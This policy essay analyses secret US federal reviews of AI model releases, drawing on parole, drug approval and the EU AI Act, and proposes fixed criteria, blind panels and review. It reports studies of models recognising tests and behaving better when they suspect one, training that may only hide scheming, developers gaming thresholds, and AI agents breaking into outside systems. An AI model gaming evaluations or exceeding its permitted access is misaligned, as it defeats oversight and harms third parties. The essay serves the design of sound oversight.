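| Power to hold a model back | The order creates none, but Commerce has used export controls | Who asked for the limits on GPT-5.6, and who cleared it |
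| Trusted partners | About 100 organizations had access by August | Their names, how officials chose them, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| Reasons | Officials have explained some decisions to companies in private | Whether companies receive written reasons based on fixed criteria |
| Appeal | The order gives nobody rights enforceable in court | Whether the framework provides an internal appeal |

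The number of trusted partners comes from *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* by Michelle De Mooy (2026), an AI governance consultant. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could delay the UK AI Security Institute's safety tests.

A company has little chance of a full court appeal against export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action. The company can still argue that a decision violated the Constitution. A court case would also be slower than private talks, which brought Fable 5 back in less than three weeks.

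### The case for secrecy

The White House argues that some of the tests involve classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. Publishing the tests could show an attacker which methods worry the government most. A developer who knew the exact tests could also train a model to score below the threshold without making it less dangerous. A parole applicant can game a published checklist too, but cannot practice it thousands of times as a model can in training.

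There is also a case for keeping the names of trusted partners secret. The government took the names from companies' confidential customer lists, and publishing the names would show attackers which organizations have a powerful hacking tool.

These arguments are much stronger for withholding the tests and the partners' names than for withholding the procedure. An attacker gains nothing from knowing whether a review can last 30 days or 60, or which official hears an appeal. Yet the government withheld all seven pages of the framework and said it could not separate out any part for release.

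Officials have also defended the secrecy on the grounds that the framework is still changing. That reason is weaker, because rules can be published while they are still being revised. The federal parole board revised its guidelines every six months and published them, and Anthropic issues numbered versions of its safety policy.

### Critics who disagree about regulation

The critics include people who want more regulation of AI and people who want less. Juan Londoño, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes requiring government approval for AI models but considers the current process worse than formal licensing. The Food and Drug Administration, his example of a heavy-handed regulator, must at least decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, while an AI company does not know what would make its model safe enough. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute,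 which favors free markets, told Semafor that the system could become "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under President Biden.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to temporarily restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its main concern is favoritism. In its hypothetical examples, officials working under unpublished rules give one political party early access to a model before an election and refuse the other, or clear a model from a company in which the president's family has invested while holding back a competitor's.

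Its suspicion has some basis in the government's wider dispute with Anthropic. In February the Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. Allies of the administration deny that this influenced the export order, according to the Brennan Center. Published criteria would help an honest official show that the same rule applied to everyone.

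The Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil liberties online, helped organize a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. More than two dozen groups from the left and right signed it, Semafor reported in September. Tim Harper of the center told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

Secrecy may also weaken the program. Companies that officials did not brief may decline to volunteer for a review they know almost nothing about. The government could then miss a dangerous model from a smaller developer while examining the large companies that already cooperate.

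### Publishing the procedure but not the tests

Several critics would accept secrecy about the tests if the procedure were public. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* also favors limiting secrecy to details that could help an attacker.

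De Mooy has worked out this position most fully. She cites export rules that publish technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government keeps its methods of assessment secret. Her proposal for AI would work as follows:

1. The government publishes the kinds of ability that trigger a review, so that a developer can predict whether its model will need one.
2. The review has a maximum length. If it runs out, the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific law to stop it.
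3. Officials choose from a fixed list of outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named law.
4. The developer receives written reasons, with only narrow cuts for national security, and can appeal to a different authority.
5. The public gets yearly figures on the number, length and results of reviews, and prompt notice of any restriction.

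This system might have produced the same outcome for GPT-5.6, which was reportedly cleared only 12 days after its limited launch. But OpenAI and its customers would have known the reasons for the limits, and excluded organizations could have learned how to qualify as partners.

Fable 5 is a harder case because a review before release might not have caught the problem. Researchers found a way around the model's safeguards, and officials acted after it was public. The government would still need an emergency power to respond to such discoveries. It could issue a short order immediately, then provide written reasons and a chance to appeal within a few days. This procedure would have allowed the June 12 shutdown but required officials to choose between the explanations they gave for it.

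It is also difficult to write a public rule for which models trigger review. Laws often use the amount of computing power used in training, because a company knows it in advance. But De Mooy warns that developers can make a model more capable through later training that uses little computing power. She would use computing power only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous abilities.

If models were released automatically at the deadline, the public rather than the company would bear the consequences of delay. The Brennan Center reports that CISA has lost about a third of its staff, so testers could run out of time through no fault of the developer. If the default were refusal, however, officials could block a model by doing nothing. De Mooy's rule seems preferable for reviews that have found no problem, provided officials can use the emergency power quickly enough when testers do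 find one.

### The European Commission's published powers

The European Union gives its regulator stronger formal powers but sets them out in a public law, the AI Act. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold using criteria listed in the Act, and it must publish a list of the models classed as posing systemic risk.

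Since August the Commission has been able to fine a company and order it to reduce a model's risks or withdraw the model from the market. For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

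The Commission does not approve models before release, so its procedure would not have let officials examine Fable 5 early. The law also leaves the Commission considerable discretion, since people can disagree about what counts as a systemic risk, and confidentiality rules may keep much of the evidence private. Unlike under the American framework, however, a company can identify the power the Commission is using and contest its use.

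By October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after AI agents from both companies broke into outside systems. Some lawyers argued that the Act exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). People outside the companies could join the argument because they could read the exemption. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Act's safeguards for companies therefore remain largely untested.

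### Three bills in Congress

Three major American proposals would replace the current ad hoc reviews with a law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had passed by early December.

Under ordinary administrative law, such a regulator would have to publish binding rules for comment, give a refused company at least brief reasons, and defend its decision in court if challenged. Congress can exempt an agency from these duties, as it largely did for export controls. By default, the regulator would give its reasons to the company and not to the public, so a bill would have to require publication for outsiders to see them routinely.

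- **The FRONTIER Act** comes from Representative Lori Trahan, who criticized the White House for withholding its framework. Her revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The power to block a model would be public, but developers would depend on the regulator to explain how dangerous is too dangerous. Courts would have less to measure a refusal against than if Congress or the regulator had set a firm standard.
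- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Every such release would then produce a decision, which would make it easier to publish criteria, approval rates and reasons. It would also make deadlines more important, because a company could not proceed while it waited. A company could challenge a refusal in court under the ordinary rules.
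- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would see much that the companies want to keep secret, so the public would rely on whatever summaries the law required. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Injured people could then bring evidence before a court without waiting for the regulator, though only after the harm.

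Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the unpublished framework could remain the main federal review until July 2028. A separate bill from Senator Mark Warner would keep the NSA in charge but make its review mandatory, with penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Making the review mandatory would not by itself let companies read the criteria.

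### Too few decisions to detect favoritism

Alabama's parole board makes thousands of decisions a year, enough to show that its approval rate changed while its applicant pool stayed the same. By contrast, the public knows of only three federal episodes involving advanced models: the restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the limited launch of GPT-5.6, and the review of Astra. There may have been more, since nobody has to disclose them.

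Favoritism is hard to prove from a few decisions, even when the pattern looks blatant. Suppose the government reviews three models from each of two companies and restricts all three from one company and none from the other. If officials had picked three of the six models at random, all three would have come from a single company one time in ten. The restricted models might also have been more dangerous. A less extreme split would be even weaker evidence of favoritism.

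Drift would be equally hard to detect. If the true approval rate fell from 80 to 50 percent, an analyst would need about 40 decisions before the change and 40 after it to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. By then the models, the tests and probably the officials would have changed.

Choosing trusted partners involves more decisions, and the 28 withheld messages could show whether officials favored certain kinds of organization. However, the index describes messages about partners that officials cleared. To compare approvals with refusals, an analyst would also need to know who asked for access and did not get it.

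There are too few decisions to rule out favoritism either. An investigator would have to compare the evidence officials had for each decision with the reasons they gave and with how they treated similar models. This would require records that the government is withholding.

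## Which lessons carry over to AI release decisions

Writers on AI policy often compare model release with drug approval but rarely with parole. In an early exception, a 2015 internet forum discussion, one commenter likened an AI confined for safety to a prisoner before a parole board, and asked why people release some dangerous prisoners but would hesitate to release a comparable AI. Another commenter replied that the AI might fake good behavior too well for the board to detect, could do much more damage, and could not be arrested again once free.

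*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes combining legal rights for AI systems with safety controls. It compares identifying dangerous systems in advance to scoring people's risk of reoffending, and to laws that keep sexually violent offenders confined because of what they might do. It is about the fair treatment of an AI accused of being dangerous. Someone designing a release process has the more practical problem of knowing which parole and sentencing tools would still work.

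### Comparing the two settings

The last column of this table is inference, because the evidence for these tools comes from criminal justice and other fields, not from trials on model releases.

| Feature | Parole | AI model release | Effect on the tools (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Often thousands a year | Perhaps a dozen a year at one company | Defeats tracking of approval rates |
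| Base rates | Known from many past releases | Unknown for the worst harms | Defeats scores fitted to outcomes |
| Feedback | Arrest and prison records | Patchy, often voluntary incident reports | Weakens outcome statistics, strengthens written predictions |
| Independence of cases | One parolee's conduct hardly affects another's | Copies share flaws, and later versions may inherit them | Weakens averages, strengthens gradual release |
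| Decider's interest | Blame for bad releases | Revenue from releases | Strengthens outside review |
| Undoing a release | The board can send a parolee back to prison | A company can withdraw a hosted model but not downloaded copies | Strengthens review before release |
| Cost of delay | Falls on the prisoner | Falls on the company and its would-be users | Strengthens deadlines in both settings |
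| Adapting to the test | Prisoners can rehearse | Models may recognize tests, and developers can train for them | Weakens known tests, strengthens fresh ones |

Although AI release decisions involve few cases, testers can collect a lot of evidence about each one, an advantage the table leaves out. A parole board usually interviews a prisoner once, while testers can run the same model through thousands of tasks from the same starting point and repeat the tests a year later on a stored copy.

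### Too few releases for statistics

Alabama's latest grant rate, about 20 percent, comes from 2,752 hearings. The standard error, which measures how much a rate typically varies by chance, is:

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 2,752) = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points

For a company that considers 12 models and has an underlying approval rate of 80 percent, it is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 12) = 0.115, or 11.5 percentage points

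Chance alone would move Alabama's rate by more than about 1.5 percentage points only one time in 20. For the company's rate, that threshold is about 23 points, so a drop from 80 to 60 percent would be weak evidence of a stricter policy.

Twelve may also be too high. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that only a few companies could train the largest models, and only once or twice a year. Companies now issue new versions faster than that. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 between June and November 2026. But decisions about versions of the same model tend to go the same way. If the 12 releases are three versions each of four models, with a correlation of 0.5 between decisions on the same model, the 12 decisions carry only as much information as 6 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 16 points.

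Scores fitted to past outcomes would work even less well for AI release decisions. The federal parole researchers built and tested theirs using records on nearly 2,500 released prisoners. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 30 models worldwide trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by early 2025. Thirty cases are too few to build and test such a score, even with perfect records of what happened after each release.

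For the gravest harms, there may be no past outcomes to learn from. Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers have no relevant historical data on loss of control over an AI system. A short record without a catastrophe is weak reassurance. After 30 such releases, the chance of a catastrophe per release could still be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a chance above 1 percent would take about 300 releases without a catastrophe, and the releases would have to be independent and equally risky.

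Shared flaws make averages misleading in another way. If 100 parolees each have a 10 percent chance of failing, about 10 will usually fail. If 100 hospitals use a model that has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, the expected number of failures is also 10, but the likely outcomes are that none fail or all 100 do. A parole board can accept a known failure rate, but a company releasing the model would do better to start with a few hospitals, where the flaw might appear before the other 90 or so depend on it.

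### Opposite pressures on the decision maker

Parole boards lean toward refusal, but a company judging its own model has an incentive to approve it, because it has spent heavily on the model and earns nothing from it until customers can use it. OpenAI's canceled release and Anthropic's pause show that companies can resist this incentive, and fear of scandal presumably helps. Still, a rule that corrects a parole board's bias could make a company's worse. A presumption of release, such as Hawaii's for low-risk prisoners, protects prisoners from an overly cautious board. A company would need a presumption against release, so that those who want to release the model have to justify it.

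*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that a drug regulator probably demands more evidence than the manufacturer would, which gives the manufacturer a reason to run more tests. The manufacturer will also return with its next drug, so it has reason to keep the regulator's trust. AI companies return even more often, so a reviewer could consider whether a company's predictions about its last model came true. A parole board can rarely do this with a first-time applicant.

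Delay also affects different people in parole and AI release decisions. Wang found that refused parole applicants may wait 1 to 15 years for another hearing. An AI company loses revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival, but it has lawyers and can call a minister or a cabinet secretary. Prisoners most need a right of appeal, but for AI companies a public record is probably more pressing, so that outsiders can see what a company obtained in private. Delay also harms the people who would have used the model, including those who defend computer systems against attack, and they usually have no say in the decision.

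### When the model recognizes the test

Prisoners can put on an act for a parole board too. In *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson (2009) reviewed the files of 310 men in the Canadian federal system. Those with psychopathy were 2.5 times more likely than the others to be granted conditional release when they applied, although psychopathy is among the best predictors of reoffending. They may have been better at persuading people.

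With AI models, researchers can directly measure the ability to spot a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of safety and ability tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. The benchmark shows that models can recognize tests when asked, but not whether they think about it unprompted or behave differently as a result.

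The evidence is mixed on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots during hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, compared with 39 percent of the others. If it suspected a test in half of the episodes, its measured rate would be about 32 percent, but its rate in real use would be 39 percent if it never suspected a test there. Suspicion did not consistently change what models did, however. One model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behavior in a simulated test, then carried out the instruction anyway. The tasks that aroused suspicion may also have differed from the rest in ways that affected the rates.

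*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its conduct. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated. A parole board cannot decline in this way, because it must grant or deny parole based on whatever the interview produced.

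Repeating tests helps less if the model behaves better in tests than in use. Running 10,000 tasks instead of 1,000 reduces the noise in an estimate but doesn't remove this bias. Records of ordinary work inside the company are probably a better check.

### Tools that work with few cases

Five tools from the earlier evidence do not depend on large numbers of similar decisions. The case for using them on AI models is an inference from how the tools work.

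**Criteria fixed before testing.** A company that sets its limit for release after seeing the results can always choose one that the model meets. Fixing the limit first takes little effort and works equally well for any number of models. The limit needs a safety margin, because tests may miss some of what a model can do. The European code of practice for AI developers asks for such a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' thresholds often lack one.

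Fixed criteria cover only the harms that their writers anticipated. Carpenter and Ezell recall that financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but never tested for a severe enough fall in housing prices. OpenAI had no threshold for flattery when it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The criteria should therefore be presumptive, so that decision makers can hold back a model that passes every test, provided they explain why.

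Whoever makes a decision should publish the reasons for it, because companies don't reliably report other people's doubts about their products. A 2015 analysis by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), described by HMP Global Learning Network, compared the agency's refusal letters with what drug companies told the public about them. The companies had left out 85 percent of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of its refusal letters, and it later announced that it would release new ones promptly. Outside testers of AI models should likewise publish their own conclusions instead of relying on the developer's summary.

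An AI company can keep a public record of exceptions to its published criteria, as a parole board can, but it will not have enough of them to count how often each reason for an exception turned out well. It can instead attach a specific prediction to each exception and check it by a set date. Without such a date, promises tend to lapse. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

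One lesson that carries over is to have several panels judge the same evidence blind, and the best model for this comes from scientific reviewing. In *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) sent 882 papers submitted to an AI conference to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the other. The committees disagreed on 23.0 percent of the papers, compared with 35.1 percent if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Many of these were borderline, but in some cases one committee had found a serious error that the other had missed.

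Drug regulators look far more consistent. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019) covers 107 applications decided by both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The EMA reported that the agencies agreed on more than 90 percent of them. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the agencies' final decisions after resubmissions differed on only two drugs. The comparison drew mostly on the agencies' published reasons.

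That figure somewhat overstates how often the agencies would agree if they worked independently. They cooperate closely, and the EMA often had later data. High approval rates also produce agreement by chance. Two agencies that each approved 95 percent of applications at random would agree 90.5 percent of the time. Reports of how often AI panels agree should therefore include the rate expected by chance.

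Panels also face the problem of small numbers. If two panels disagreed on 3 of 12 models, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent. Panels would be useful mainly for exposing an overlooked flaw or an ambiguous criterion in a particular case, since a single disagreement is enough to do that.

**Reviewers should be able to reverse both approvals and refusals.** Companies lean toward approval, but nobody knows how strongly, so a reviewer who can only block releases may overcorrect. A reviewer whom the public blames only for bad releases will also soon lean toward refusal, as parole boards do. Allowing both kinds of reversal reduces that risk. Review of an approval should finish before the launch, because some releases cannot be undone, while a refusal can be reversed at any time.

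The reviewer also has to be independent. Ziosi and colleagues describe supposedly external audits in which the developer picked the auditor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. One proposed remedy is for a regulator to keep a list of auditors and assign them in rotation.

### An invented release record

The company, model and numbers in this example are all invented. The company wants to release a model that can carry out tasks on a computer. It also plans to offer teams that defend computer networks a version with fewer safeguards.

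| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| May 4: criteria | General release requires success on no more than 20 of 100 unpublished cyberattack tasks, and no more than 10 unauthorized actions in 1,000 office tasks. The 1 percent limit also applies separately to tasks in which the model shows no suspicion of a test. A model that misses one limit goes to vetted customers only. Vetted defenders may have the second version if it succeeds on no more than 60 attack tasks. |
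| June 8: results | The main version succeeds on 17 attack tasks and takes 14 unauthorized actions. The defenders' version succeeds on 48 attack tasks. |
| June 12: panels | Two of three panels recommend vetted customers only for the main version. The third recommends general release. All three would give defenders their version. |
| June 15: decision | Executives approve general release as an exception, because a new filter blocks 11 of the 14 actions. They predict no more than 5 in 1,000 fresh tasks. They refuse the defenders' version to 20 hospitals, saying they lack the staff to vet them. |
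| June 25: review | With the filter on, the model takes 12 unauthorized actions in 1,000 fresh tasks. Fourteen of the hospitals had already passed vetting for an earlier model. The reviewer limits the main version to vetted customers and gives the 14 hospitals access. |

The criteria mattered on June 8. The model took 14 unauthorized actions in 1,000 tasks, or 1.4 percent, which someone eager to launch could have called close enough to the 1 percent limit. The separate limit for tasks in which the model showed no suspicion also mattered. The model took 13 unauthorized actions in those 800 tasks, or 1.6 percent, and 1 in the 200 tasks where it showed suspicion, or 0.5 percent. The difference could easily be chance, but the company had agreed beforehand to apply the limit to both the overall rate and the rate in tasks without suspicion.

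The panels received the same file and did not see the company's name, the planned launch date or one another's opinions. The dissenting panel considered five of the unauthorized actions harmless, such as opening a folder that the test's designers had forgotten to lock. This view is reasonable, and the criteria did not cover harmless actions. The company should decide whether they count before its next model. If it changed the definition now, it would be fitting the standard to a result it had already seen.

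The executives were entitled to make an exception, and their reason was specific enough to test. The reviewer found that engineers had built the filter using the same 14 actions it was meant to block, so its success on them proved little. If the filter had brought the rate down to 5 in 1,000, the reviewer would have seen 12 or more actions only about one time in 200, so the prediction was almost certainly wrong. But if the true rate were 10 in 1,000, exactly at the limit, 12 or more would occur about 30 percent of the time. The evidence therefore could not show that the model was over the limit, and only the rule written on May 4 settled who should get the benefit of the doubt.

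The reviewer had to check the refusal differently, because no test result could show that the hospitals had already passed vetting. This meant looking at the company's own files, as the auditors of federal parole sometimes had to look at the prosecutor's files.

When the company publishes the record, it can withhold the attack tasks and the hospitals' names. The record should include the condition for ending the restriction, which is no more than 10 unauthorized actions in another 1,000 fresh tasks. Customers then know what must happen before the restriction ends, unlike Anthropic's customers during its current pause.

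### Thresholds that go out of date

AI can change faster than the rules for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models were plainly among the most capable, but thresholds written before they existed failed to cover them. The invented company's 100 attack tasks could become useless just as quickly if its next model solved nearly all of them.

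This is a good argument for replacing tests often, but a much weaker one against fixing them before each decision. The company needs its criteria to stay fixed only for the few weeks between testing and release, and it can revise them afterward, as the federal parole board regularly did. To keep results comparable, testers can also run the previous model on the new tasks. If the old model solved 17 of the old tasks and solves 6 of the new ones, the difference shows how much harder the test has become.

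The objection becomes stronger if models start to learn continuously from use, a possibility the same work raises. There would then be no finished model to approve. The company could test at fixed intervals, or whenever the model's abilities had changed by a set amount, but this would resemble supervising a parolee more than deciding whether to grant parole. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* favors regulating the company instead of the model, partly for this reason.

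### Training to a published test

Keeping a threshold secret does little to stop developers from training models to score just below it, because the developer usually runs the tests itself and knows the threshold anyway. Outsiders can help prevent this by keeping some of the test tasks hidden from the developer.

A developer may train a model, deliberately or not, to fail the attack tasks the developer knows about. Comparing the model's results on those tasks with its results on equally difficult tasks unknown to the developer can reveal this. If the model succeeds on 8 of 100 known tasks and 25 of 100 unknown ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

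This check will miss a model that has learned to recognize tests in general, since it would behave well on both sets. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to scheme, or secretly pursue hidden aims. The training reduced covert behavior but made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models noticing the test. The objection is right to this extent, and changing how criteria are written or published won't fix the problem. Researchers need better tests, and until they have them, a pass should count for less than a failure.

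### Drug and aircraft approval as models

Many people who want the government to approve AI models have drug approval in mind. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug", as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reports. Drug approval is in some ways a closer comparison than parole, because a company applies to sell a product and knows more about it than the regulator, who can demand tests and refuse permission.

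Drug approval also shows that a gatekeeper can use statistics even when it decides few cases. The FDA approved only 46 novel drugs in 2025, by RAPS's count, but the patient records in each application provide large samples. AI testers can produce large samples too, but an AI model, unlike a drug, might recognize that it is being tested and behave better during the test.

Carpenter and Ezell list other conditions that drug approval relies on. The regulator can identify the product, because a molecule stays the same after approval. It knows most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and has established ways to measure them. It can also see when a company is running a trial. AI models meet these conditions poorly. Customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which may change how dangerous it is, and many of the possible harms have never happened. Carpenter and Ezell conclude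 that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, though they could develop. The FDA began in 1906 with the power to remove drugs from the market and gained the power to refuse them only in the 1930s.

Aircraft approval has two features worth copying. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that the Federal Aviation Administration first certifies an aircraft's design, including all its component parts, then separately certifies the manufacturer to make duplicates. AI models are trivial to duplicate, so only the design stage is useful for them. It would mean approving a model together with its tools and safeguards, and requiring a new review when any of them changed substantially. Ziosi and colleagues note that the aviation regulator also sets a limit on how often catastrophic accidents may occur, whereas each AI company sets its own limit. But a numerical limit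 is useful only if engineers can estimate whether a design meets it, which they cannot do for most AI risks.

Parole is the better guide where measurement is weak and someone still has to decide, because written reasons and blind panels were designed for judgments that no formula can make. A regulator could combine the two approaches by type of risk. Just Security argues that cyberattack ability is the most testable danger, because a model either exploits a flaw or it doesn't. The regulator could set a drug-style threshold for that ability and use structured judgment for dangers such as deception, moving each one to a threshold as the tests improve.

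All these comparisons leave out the use of a model before its release. A prisoner stays in prison until the board decides, and an unapproved drug mostly goes unused, but an AI company often puts its most advanced model to work on its own projects well before it considers a release. Ziosi and colleagues report that little is known about how companies make that earlier decision. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* calls the test-then-release approach inadequate by itself, though possibly useful alongside others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone having approved a public release. The criteria, the panels and the reviewer would therefore have to be in place before a model starts work inside the company, when there is less evidence about it and no launch to postpone.
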